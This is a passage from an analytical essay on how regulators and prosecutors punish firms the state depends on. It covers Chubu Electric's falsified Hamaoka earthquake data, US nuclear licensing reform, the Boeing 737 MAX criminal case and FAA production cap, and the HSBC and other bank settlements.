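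These decisions show that the NRA can resist the government's wishes, but the state gave up less than it would have if the NRA had shut down a working plant. The reactors had been idle for about a decade, and the country had already replaced their output, mostly with imported fuel. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa might not have reopened sooner even without the ban, since the surrounding prefecture did not agree to a restart until late 2025. The NRA also only had to withhold approval to keep the reactors idle, whereas a regulator that wants to stop a running plant has to act and take the blame for the disruption.

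The NRA has forced running reactors to stop at least once. In April 2019 it refused to give utilities more time to build the backup control centres that its rules required in case of terrorist attack. It had relaxed the timetable once before, so the utilities may have hoped for another extension. Kyushu Electric missed the deadline and had to shut down both reactors at its Sendai plant for several months in 2020. But the NRA only had to let a published deadline take effect, and Kyushu Electric could end the shutdown by finishing the work.

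### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company closed its reactors in 2011 at the government's request and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of them. To pass the review, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience.

Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of simulated seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. An inquiry by outside lawyers found that employees had worked backwards, picking the wave they wanted and then choosing 19 others that made it look average (Xinhua, *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator*, 2026). As an invented example, if an honest set of simulations would have averaged 100 on some scale of strength, employees who wanted to use a wave of 80 could discard strong waves and keep weaker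 ones until the set averaged 80. The lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments they had reason to suspect.

The NRA did not notice, and in September 2023 it broadly approved Chubu's estimate, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). The newspaper quoted Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, who thought the subject was so specialised that the company's own managers had probably failed to check it. The NRA found out only because a whistleblower contacted it in February 2025. Although the NRA was independent, it still depended on Chubu for the facts after more than nine years of review, so p, the chance of detecting a breach, was low for the same reason as at NISA.

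The NRA acted quickly once it had proof, suspending the review after Chubu admitted the falsification in December 2025. The scandal became public on 5 January 2026, and two days later the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called it "a serious challenge to safety regulation". He said that the review would have to start again or end in rejection, and that the NRA would not wait for the company's inquiry before deciding, according to Associated Press' *Japan's nuclear watchdog halts plant's reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026). Only 13 of Japan's 57 commercial reactors were then operating, and the government was pressing for more because of energy costs and carbon emissions. The industry ministry nonetheless ordered Chubu to explain the causes and propose remedies by 6 April, as The Independent's *Japan's 'most dangerous' nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake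 safety data* reported.

On 14 September 2026 Chubu said it would withdraw both applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. The lawyers had found that employees felt pressured by senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The company submitted an improvement plan in late November (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

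Chubu lost about a decade of work on the restart and its two most senior people. This is a heavy penalty by the industry's standards, though part of it resulted from the company's own decision to withdraw. The prospect of such a penalty did not deter the fraud. Employees who manipulated the data may have doubted that the NRA would reject a plant the government wanted, but a simpler explanation is that they did not expect to be caught. Separating a regulator from the industry ministry can make it more willing to punish, but does much less to help it detect false calculations.

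### The American regulator after the split

The United States had separated promotion from regulation almost four decades before Japan. Its Atomic Energy Commission had a mandate both to develop nuclear power and to license it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 divided the commission, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC has five commissioners, who serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The act says the president may remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

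On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which kept the NRC as a separate agency but told it to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The order also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide on extending the life of existing ones. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order pressed the NRC to consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. This brings back part of the dual mandate that Congress ended in 1974.

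The argument for the order is that a regulator concerned only with safety gets blamed for accidents but not for power stations that nobody builds. Delay also does harm, including pollution from fossil fuels the country burns instead. The order says that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and that only two new ones have entered commercial operation since. It also criticises the NRC's practice of charging applicants by the hour, which gives the agency an income from long reviews. Congress had already been trying to speed up licensing since 2019, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026).

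A year after the order, the NRC had issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. It had also renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, its fastest review of that kind. The regulator's share of the blame for the earlier stagnation is less clear. Utilities cancelled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s as costs rose and demand grew more slowly than expected. In 2017 the owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned two reactors that the NRC had already licensed, because they had become too expensive. The Hamaoka case also supports the reformers on one point, since nine years of review did not protect the NRA from false data.

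The objection to the deadlines is that they penalise only delay. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the order enforces them by limiting the fees the NRC can recover. The NRC therefore loses money if it takes too long, but not if it overlooks a defect that comes to light 20 years later. A missed deadline does not give the applicant a licence, so the NRC can still refuse one. But to refuse a complex application, the agency needs staff who can find its faults, and it is losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most experienced staff were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts.

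Other changes reduce the number of people who check an application. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse test data and analysis from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense departments. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that this could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data may be classified. The NRC replied that it would still conduct its own reviews, and added a passage confirming that safety standards stay the same. A rule published in November limits the work of the NRC's expert advisory committee on reactor safety to what the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported that the committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals or assess the NRC's safety research every three years. The November rule will take effect in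 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

Outsiders will also have less time to contest a licence. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), new hearing rules set strict completion dates and no longer require NRC staff to compile a file of documents for the parties, but the agency dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers. The faster hearing tracks do not apply to enforcement cases. Most of the reforms so far concern permission to build and operate, and it is too early to know whether the NRC will punish violations less often.

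Some safety rules have changed too. The NRC's new licensing rules for advanced reactors omit a proposed requirement that operators keep public radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, and refer instead to the agency's general radiation standards. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, suggests that this may indicate how the NRC will treat the principle elsewhere.

The president's power over the commissioners probably matters more for enforcement than any of these rules. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, without citing any of the grounds for removal in the 1974 act. A commissioner considering whether to stop a reactor that the White House favours now has to consider that he could lose his job for it, and the reactor's owner can see that too. A Japanese prime minister could remove an NRA commissioner for such a decision only by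 alleging incapacity or misconduct and getting both houses of parliament to agree.

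## Boeing: criminal charges and limits on production

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The company later admitted this, but no court has convicted it. After a different failure on a 737 in January 2024, the FAA limited how many of the aircraft Boeing could build each month, and it kept a limit in place while the criminal case failed.

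The United States would find Boeing much harder to replace than BP. The Pentagon could buy fuel elsewhere, but only Boeing and Europe's Airbus make large airliners in quantity. At the end of April 2026 Boeing had more than 6,200 commercial aircraft on order, and new customers for the 737 MAX had to wait until the 2030s, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing also builds tankers, helicopters and fighters for the armed forces, and in March 2025 President Trump announced that it would build the Air Force's next fighter, the F-47. It employs about 170,000 people, most of them in the United States. Boeing orders have also featured prominently in trade agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and South Korea, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

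### What Boeing kept from the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Under Organization Designation Authorization, delegates on Boeing's payroll inspect designs and aircraft and certify on the FAA's behalf that they meet the rules. This gives the FAA expertise it could not easily hire, but a delegate who rejects an aircraft delays his own employer's sales. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations that included interfering with delegates' independence, Insurance Journal reported. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 the delegate considered non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

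A House committee that investigated the two crashes concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. But the crime prosecutors charged concerned pilot training, which the FAA decided on itself, relying on Boeing for the facts. Boeing accepted the prosecutors' account of what happened, which is attached to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they made its nose pitch up during a tight, high-speed turn. Airlines would not normally fly this manoeuvre, but an aircraft has to handle it acceptably to win approval. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. At first MCAS could act only at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later lowered the minimum to 0.2, so MCAS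 could also act around take-off and landing.

One group of FAA officials decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, and another decided how much training pilots needed before switching to it from the older 737. Boeing told the airworthiness officials about the wider speed range but did not tell the training officials. Carrigan expected dividing a regulator's tasks to cause this kind of coordination problem.

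Boeing had a financial reason to keep the training officials uninformed. It had designed the aircraft to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" would have required sessions in a full-flight simulator, making the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally chose Level B. Three months later Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". After learning this, he did not correct the FAA's understanding, and he told the training officials to delete MCAS from their report. According to *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025), most pilots had never heard of the system. In both crashes MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly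 because of faulty readings from a single sensor.

### From a suspended charge to a rejected plea

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with it the same day. Boeing agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million, according to FlightGlobal. The fine equalled the prosecutors' estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, and was only about a tenth of the total. Boeing also promised to build a programme to prevent and detect fraud, but the agreement did not require an outside monitor.

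Prosecutors had negotiated the agreement without consulting the families. When a representative of the Ethiopian crash victims' relatives contacted the department in February 2020, officials replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. They later apologised and blamed an internal miscommunication. Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas found that the department had violated the families' right to confer under the Crime Victims' Rights Act. He wrote in 2023 that people could fairly call Boeing's offence the "deadliest corporate crime" in American history. But he held that he had no authority to change the agreement. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed in December 2023 that judges cannot revise such terms.

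The three years were due to end on 7 January 2024. On 5 January a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement because its anti-fraud programme did not adequately cover the factories. Prosecutors found that workers often did jobs out of sequence, which makes defects more likely, and that senior executives had prioritised moving aircraft through the factory over reducing out-of-sequence work. Boeing had received numerous reports that workers had failed to record removing parts. It had also disclosed in April 2024 that employees at its South Carolina plant had stamped records to show work as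 complete when it was not. A Boeing employee relies on these records when certifying to the FAA that a finished aircraft is safe to fly.

Prosecutors and Boeing then agreed that the company would plead guilty, pay a further fine, serve three years' probation, accept an independent monitor and spend $455 million on compliance. The Justice Department calculated that this spending would raise Boeing's annual compliance budget about 75% above what the company had planned.

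O'Connor rejected the plea on 5 December 2024 and gave two reasons in his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024). The first was that prosecutors would choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion", which he believed would make race a factor. The second was that the deal sidelined the court. The monitor would report to prosecutors, Boeing could veto one of their six candidates, and O'Connor could not treat a refusal to follow the monitor's anti-fraud advice as a breach of probation. He thought the public interest required the court to step in because prosecutors had supervised Boeing for three years and failed to make it comply.

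### How prosecutors withdrew the charge

O'Connor scheduled a trial for June 2025. Before it began, the Justice Department, now under the Trump administration, signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on 29 May and asked him to dismiss the charge. The department valued the deal at more than $1.1 billion. Boeing would pay $444.5 million to the families and a second fine of $243.6 million, and would spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. About 40% of the total was therefore money Boeing would spend on itself, and the agreement counted spending from July 2024, ten months before it was signed. Boeing would hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing instead of having a monitor.

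| | Deferred prosecution, 2021 | Guilty plea, 2024 (rejected) | Non-prosecution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Suspended | Conviction | Dropped |
| Fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million more | $243.6 million more |
| Payment to families | $500 million | For the judge to decide | $444.5 million |
| Outside supervision | No monitor | Monitor whom prosecutors choose | Consultant whom Boeing chooses |
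| Judge's power | Could not revise the terms | Could reject the deal | Could refuse dismissal only for bad faith |

The two fines totalled $487.2 million. The law caps the fine at twice the gain or loss that prosecutors can prove, and they said they could prove only the $243.6 million saved on training. In the earlier condition, S was twice g, so the fines alone would deter a firm only if it expected at least a 50% chance that the government would catch and fine it. Boeing lost far more when regulators around the world grounded the aircraft for 20 months. But a manager who didn't expect the concealment to contribute to a crash would have ignored that risk.

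In its *Government's Consolidated Reply in Support of Its Rule 48(a) Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the Justice Department said that it might lose at trial because a jury had already acquitted the chief technical pilot and Boeing intended to dispute that it had breached the 2021 agreement. It added that even after a conviction, a judge might award the families nothing, because calculating each victim's losses could require hundreds of small trials. Prosecutors also said they lacked the evidence to charge Boeing with an offence relating to the deaths. They no longer considered a monitor necessary because Boeing had spent a year carrying out an improvement plan that the FAA had demanded.

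According to Yamat and Stengle, the department said that relatives of 110 victims either supported settling before trial or did not oppose the deal, while nearly 100 families opposed it. One widow with two young children wrote that she wanted the case to end so that they could stop reliving it. Opponents argued that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction, objected to the size of the fine and the loss of the monitor, and asked O'Connor to appoint a special prosecutor.

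O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with much of the opponents' argument. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he called the Justice Department's talk of litigation risk "unserious". Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime, and the 2021 agreement let prosecutors alone decide whether Boeing had breached it. The pilot's acquittal did not help Boeing, because he had defended himself as a scapegoat for wider failings at the company. A year earlier prosecutors had insisted that Boeing could not reform without a monitor, but they now trusted it to pick a consultant. O'Connor concluded that the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep air passengers safe.

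Judge O'Connor granted the motion because he believed the law gave him no choice. Prosecutors usually make non-prosecution agreements before filing charges and need no judge's approval for them (Washington Legal Foundation, 2025). Here they had already filed a charge, and Rule 48(a) of the federal criminal rules allows them to drop one only with the court's permission. But the Fifth Circuit requires judges to presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith. A judge can refuse if prosecutors give no real reasons or if something other than their view of the public interest clearly motivates them, such as a bribe or a dislike of the victim, but not just because he thinks their judgement is poor. Boeing (2025) reminded O'Connor that in 2005 the Fifth Circuit had ordered another judge of his court to dismiss an indictment.

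Denying the motion to dismiss would probably have made little difference. The agreement committed prosecutors not to pursue the case even if O'Connor denied it, and a court cannot make them hold a trial. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, objected on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that in the rule's history of more than 70 years, prosecutors had never made such a binding promise before asking a judge for dismissal (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*).

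The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The three judges held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately before the 2025 deal, and cited earlier cases in which the government had made non-prosecution promises before a dismissal. They also held that the victims' rights law did not allow the court to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. The families' challenge to the 2021 agreement failed because Boeing's breach had released the government from it, leaving nothing to set aside. Cassell complained that the same court had called that challenge premature in 2023. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

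O'Connor had real power only over the guilty plea, the toughest of the three settlements. He used that power to seek stronger supervision of Boeing, and the case ended with weaker supervision that he could not block. His ruling was only one cause, since a new administration took office six weeks later and might have treated Boeing gently anyway. But the plea would have been hard to undo once he accepted it. When judges can reject guilty pleas but not milder agreements, prosecutors facing a demanding judge have a reason to choose the milder ones.

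### Did dependence save Boeing from a conviction?

Prosecutors never said that they spared Boeing because the country needed it. The 2025 agreement lists the considerations behind it, including the seriousness of the fraud, Boeing's breach, its later improvements and the FAA's closer oversight. Prosecutors did not cite Boeing's military work, exports or workforce in the agreement or in their brief to O'Connor. They could have done so openly, because the department's guidelines tell them to weigh the harm that charging a company would do to employees and the public. That concern grew after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was indicted in 2002 and then collapsed. In BP's case, by contrast, the EPA lawyer who had considered a ban said the Pentagon's needs were the obstacle.

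The evidence that dependence influenced the decision is therefore circumstantial. The administration had just chosen Boeing to build a fighter. It was also promoting the company's aircraft abroad, and a trial over the deaths of 346 people would have made that awkward. On 14 May 2025 Trump attended a ceremony in Doha at which Qatar Airways ordered up to 210 Boeing aircraft. Two days later prosecutors told the families that they might drop the charge.

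However, the government depended on Boeing just as much in July 2024, when the Biden administration insisted on a guilty plea, so dependence alone cannot explain why the Justice Department's position changed within a year. The new administration was also easing corporate criminal enforcement in general. On 12 May 2025 the head of the department's Criminal Division told prosecutors to impose monitors more sparingly, which would explain why Boeing was given a consultant instead of a monitor, even if the department had no special concern for the company.

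A conviction would also have done less collateral harm than it might seem. BP's guilty plea under the Clean Water Act automatically barred one of its facilities from federal contracts, but after a conviction for conspiracy to defraud, officials decide whether to exclude the company. The Pentagon could have kept buying from Boeing, as the Air Force did when it twice waived a suspension of the company's rocket-launch units. The government's dependence on Boeing probably better explains why neither administration seriously tried to exclude the company from contracts than why prosecutors gave up the plea.

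### The FAA's limit on production

On 24 January 2024, within three weeks of the door-plug failure, the FAA announced that it would not let Boeing increase production of the 737 MAX or open new assembly lines for it until the company had fixed its quality problems. This limited Boeing to building 38 of the aircraft a month. The FAA could impose the cap without going to court because a manufacturer needs its approval for how it builds aircraft.

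In February 2024 the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce an improvement plan, which the company submitted at the end of May. The FAA and Boeing agreed on six measures of progress, including the hours workers spent redoing faulty work, shortages of parts from suppliers, and the number of unfinished jobs on aircraft leaving the factory. These were sensible measures, given what prosecutors had found about out-of-sequence work. The production cap also removed some of the reason for rushing, because a factory that cannot raise its output gains less by moving incomplete aircraft down the line.

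The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025 and approved an increase to 47 in May 2026. Before the second increase, Boeing tested its production system at the higher rate, and FAA inspectors carried out what the agency called "extensive reviews" of the assembly lines. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has said he plans to raise the monthly rate by five aircraft about every six months, and eventually to reach 63.

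The FAA's cap of 38 aircraft a month restricted Boeing little for its first 16 months. Boeing built far fewer than that during 2024, first because it slowed production to fix its problems and then because its machinists went on strike for seven weeks, and it did not return to 38 until about May 2025. By October 2026 Ortberg did not expect steady production of 47 a month until 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributed the delay to slow wing production. The FAA still controls further growth, however. A new assembly line north of Seattle passed an important regulatory test in November 2026, but it must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

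A rough calculation puts an upper limit on what the cap cost Boeing. If the company could have built five more aircraft a month than the FAA allowed from May 2025 to May 2026, the cap would have delayed 60 aircraft, worth $3.3 billion at an assumed price of $55 million each. That is more than 13 times the second criminal fine. The true cost is probably much lower, because Boeing's trouble in reaching 47 aircraft a month suggests that it could not have expanded so quickly. Boeing also kept most of the sales, since airlines that cancelled would have had to join the queue at Airbus. The airlines bore part of the cost by flying older aircraft for longer.

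There is some evidence that quality has improved. Ortberg said in October 2026 that Boeing had improved its rework by 40% since the start of 2025, though this is the company's own figure. Boeing's decision to pay for another 737 line is more persuasive because of the expense. The company had once hoped to build 57 aircraft a month at its main 737 factory, but Ortberg now says it can't do so "with our current safety and quality processes". The FAA's two approvals are further evidence, if its reviews were as thorough as it claims. It is uncertain how much the cap contributed to any improvement, because Boeing also replaced its senior leadership after the accident and the FAA had more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

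### Why the cap was easier to use than a prosecution

The FAA could withhold approval until Boeing had shown that it deserved it, as Japan's nuclear regulator could with Tepco's idle reactors, without having to persuade a jury or a judge who doubted the terms. The cap also did little collateral damage, since it grounded no aircraft, closed no factory and left the Pentagon's orders unaffected. The FAA could raise the limit in steps, so it never had to choose between the whole penalty and none.

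The cap has not faced as hard a test as the Japanese ban on moving fuel, which lasted even after the prime minister said he wanted the reactors running. Boeing appears to have sought each increase only when it was confident of getting it. It is still unknown whether the FAA would refuse an increase that the White House wanted, perhaps to fill an order in a trade agreement.

The cap and the prosecution also addressed different misconduct. The FAA was trying to correct poor workmanship, whereas prosecutors had charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA. Yet prosecutors relied on the FAA's closer oversight when they dropped their demand for a monitor. That oversight was a doubtful substitute because Boeing had misled the FAA. An independent monitor could have checked whether the company was telling the agency the truth.

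That question matters more now that Boeing's growth depends on its performance figures. Boeing's own workers record much of the data behind them, such as hours of rework and unfinished jobs, and the false stamps in South Carolina show that such records can be wrong. In September 2025 the FAA also let Boeing's staff resume issuing some of the final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, which it had stopped them doing in 2019.

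## Large banks: softened prosecutions and capped growth

In March 2002 federal prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees, because its staff had destroyed documents about their client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. Clients had already begun to leave, and the indictment caused many more to leave quickly. A jury convicted the firm in June. Federal rules bar a convicted felon from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up its licences and its main business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

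Many of Andersen's staff moved to rival firms and took their clients with them, so American companies could still get audits, but they had four large auditors to choose from instead of five. When prosecutors found that one of the four, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters, they settled for a deferred prosecution agreement.

A large bank is vulnerable in the same two ways as Andersen. Its depositors and lenders can withdraw their money within hours if they lose confidence in it, and it needs a licence that regulators may revoke after a conviction. New Economic Perspectives' *The Second Great Betrayal* (2012) quotes Andrew Bailey, a senior British bank regulator, who thought some banks had grown too large to prosecute and called this "another version of too important to fail". Days earlier, the American government had decided not to seek a conviction of HSBC, Britain's largest bank.

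### HSBC and the warning from London

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, from 2006 to 2010 HSBC's American bank employed far too few people to check for money laundering. For most of that time it put Mexico in its lowest risk category, and it failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. HSBC companies had also processed about $660 million in payments for customers in countries under American sanctions, often after removing the countries' names, and some payment messages included instructions such as "do not mention Iran".

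In December 2012 HSBC admitted all this, signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement and accepted an independent monitor. It forfeited $1.256 billion and paid regulators another $665 million, about $1.92 billion in total.

Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee. The staff obtained internal Treasury emails after three years of requests and a subpoena, but the Justice Department gave them no records of its decision. According to Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department*, the committee never formally adopted the report, although no member dissented from it.

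On 4 September 2012, the head of the Justice Department's money-laundering section told American and British regulators on a conference call that prosecutors might seek a guilty plea from HSBC. This surprised officials at the Financial Services Authority (FSA), HSBC's British regulator. Six days later George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and copied the letter to the Treasury Secretary. He suggested that American authorities were treating British banks more harshly than American ones, and warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble across Europe and Asia.

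When the regulators spoke again the next day, an official from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks, said that after a guilty plea the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter, and could not rule one out. The FSA's representatives replied that even the threat of revocation could cause "a global financial disaster", though they did not argue directly against a prosecution. Justice Department officials then stopped joining the weekly calls. On 7 November Attorney General Eric Holder met HSBC's executives and offered them a deferred prosecution agreement, which he wanted to announce within a week.

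The committee's staff conclude that Holder and his colleagues overruled their own specialists because they feared the financial consequences. The emails make this likely but do not prove it, because the Treasury officials who wrote them did not take part in the decision. Holder's testimony is better evidence, and more direct than anything a prosecutor said in Boeing's case. In March 2013 he told senators that some institutions had become so large that charging them might damage the national or even the world economy, and that this had "an inhibiting influence" on prosecutors. Two months later he said this statement had been misconstrued and insisted that banks were "not too big to jail".

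Even if HSBC had been convicted, the OCC would still have decided whether to hold a hearing and then whether to revoke the bank's charter. Most of the feared collateral damage therefore depended on the OCC, and prosecutors did not persuade it to commit itself in advance. Loretta Lynch, whose office helped bring the case, later recalled that regulators had explained the law but would not say how they would use their discretion, and that they gave no substantive opinion on the economic effects of a charge (Lynch 2015, *Nomination of Loretta E. Lynch to be Attorney General*). A senior Treasury official testified that his department had told prosecutors it could offer no meaningful assessment of those effects. As far as Lynch knew, nobody at the Justice Department consulted an economist. If prosecutors did spare HSBC a conviction because the state depended on it, they acted on a danger that no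 American agency had measured.

Others had reasons to make the danger sound large. According to Mondaq, Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in a September 2012 speech that he had often heard in his conference room "sober predictions that a company or bank might fail if we indict". The FSA was a more neutral expert than a defendant's lawyer, but it was also defending a British bank. Dan Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, complained that autumn that the FSA was taking a "light touch" on enforcement at the industry's request.

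HSBC also improved an offer that Justice Department officials had described as "take-it-or-leave-it". Under the first draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would have lost the entire year's bonus. The final version covered only senior executives and provided that they "could" lose it. HSBC also obtained conditional protection from prosecution for some previously disclosed payments involving people and organisations on American terrorism and weapons lists. It agreed nearly a month after Holder's deadline.

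Competition between enforcers counteracted this leniency. In August 2012 New York State's bank regulator ordered another British bank, Standard Chartered, to answer charges that it had processed at least $250 billion in illegal transactions with Iran. The bank risked losing its New York licence and settled eight days later, while federal agencies were still investigating the same conduct. One Treasury lawyer wrote that federal officials were now rushing the HSBC case at "almost alarming speed" so that New York would not beat them again. A state regulator's threats are more credible to a bank because the regulator has less reason than the Treasury to worry about the world economy.

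### The Justice Department's defence

Lynch argued that the agreement achieved more than a trial could have. American money-laundering law covers only banks operating in the United States, but HSBC promised to apply American standards, or stricter ones, everywhere it did business. The bank also replaced nearly all the senior managers responsible for the failures and took back some of their bonuses. The judge who approved the agreement said it accomplished "a great deal".

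This is a good argument against insisting on a trial, but the specialists had suggested a guilty plea, and a plea agreement can include the same promises. Boeing's rejected plea agreement, for example, would have combined a conviction with a monitor and required spending on compliance.

The department also denied that economic harm had decided the matter. *Who Is Too Big to Fail* (Raman, 2013) traced the department's guidelines on harm to employees and the public back to 1999. Mythili Raman, by then acting head of the Criminal Division, told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that such harm was one of nine factors and "never the dispositive factor". She pointed out that Japanese subsidiaries of UBS and RBS had recently agreed to plead guilty to fraud. But convicting a subsidiary spares the parent's licences, so those pleas did not show that prosecutors were willing to convict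 a parent bank.

Raman added that prosecutors never weigh collateral harm when deciding whether to charge an individual. Imprisoning a compliance manager does not endanger a bank's depositors, so prosecutors should be able to threaten individuals with prison even when the state depends heavily on their bank. Yet they charged nobody at HSBC, and the state's dependence on the bank does not explain why. Lynch said that prosecutors had carefully considered whether they had enough admissible evidence, but secrecy rules prevented her from discussing it. In a large bank, many people share responsibility for a failure to monitor transactions, which makes it hard to prove that any one of them committed a crime.

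When the agreement expired in December 2017, the bank said that it had "lived up to all of its commitments" and that the department would ask a court to dismiss the charges (HSBC's *Expiration of 2012 Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2017)). Outsiders could not easily check whether the bank had kept its commitments, because a federal appeals court reversed a judge's 2016 order to release one of the monitor's reports.

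### Guilty pleas without losing a licence

In 2014 prosecutors addressed the problem of licences by consulting regulators before seeking a plea. That May Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, pleaded guilty to helping American clients evade tax and agreed to pay about $2.6 billion. Regulators had already indicated that they would not revoke its licences, and its share price rose the morning after the plea. The Labor Department later exempted the bank from a rule that would have restricted its work for pension funds.

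BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, pleaded guilty weeks later to moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba in breach of American sanctions. The French president had written to President Obama to object to the size of the likely penalty, much as Osborne had written about HSBC, but this time prosecutors insisted on a conviction. BNP paid $8.97 billion, more than four times what HSBC had paid, although it had moved far more money illegally. New York's regulator let BNP keep its licence but barred it for a year from directly processing dollar payments for the business lines most involved. The ban began six months after the plea, giving BNP time to arrange for other banks to handle the payments.

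In 2015 the parent companies of Citigroup's and JPMorgan Chase's main banks agreed to plead guilty to rigging currency markets, so the method worked for the largest American banks too.

None of these banks failed because of its plea. Regulators had removed the danger of losing a charter beforehand, so the banks' survival does not refute the FSA's warning about that danger. But it suggests that American officials could have removed the danger for HSBC as well. A financial disaster required a further decision by a regulator after a conviction, though Osborne had described the two as almost a single event.

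A conviction that protects the licence is more credible (q rises) because it does less collateral damage, but it is also less severe (S falls) because losing the licence was the part of the penalty that banks feared most. The remaining penalty is mainly a fine and some embarrassment. BNP's fine was still large enough to matter. Credit Suisse's conviction did not end the offence. In May 2025 one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty to hiding more than $4 billion in offshore accounts, some of it after the 2014 plea, and the Justice Department said that the bank had broken its earlier agreement.

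### Capping a bank's size

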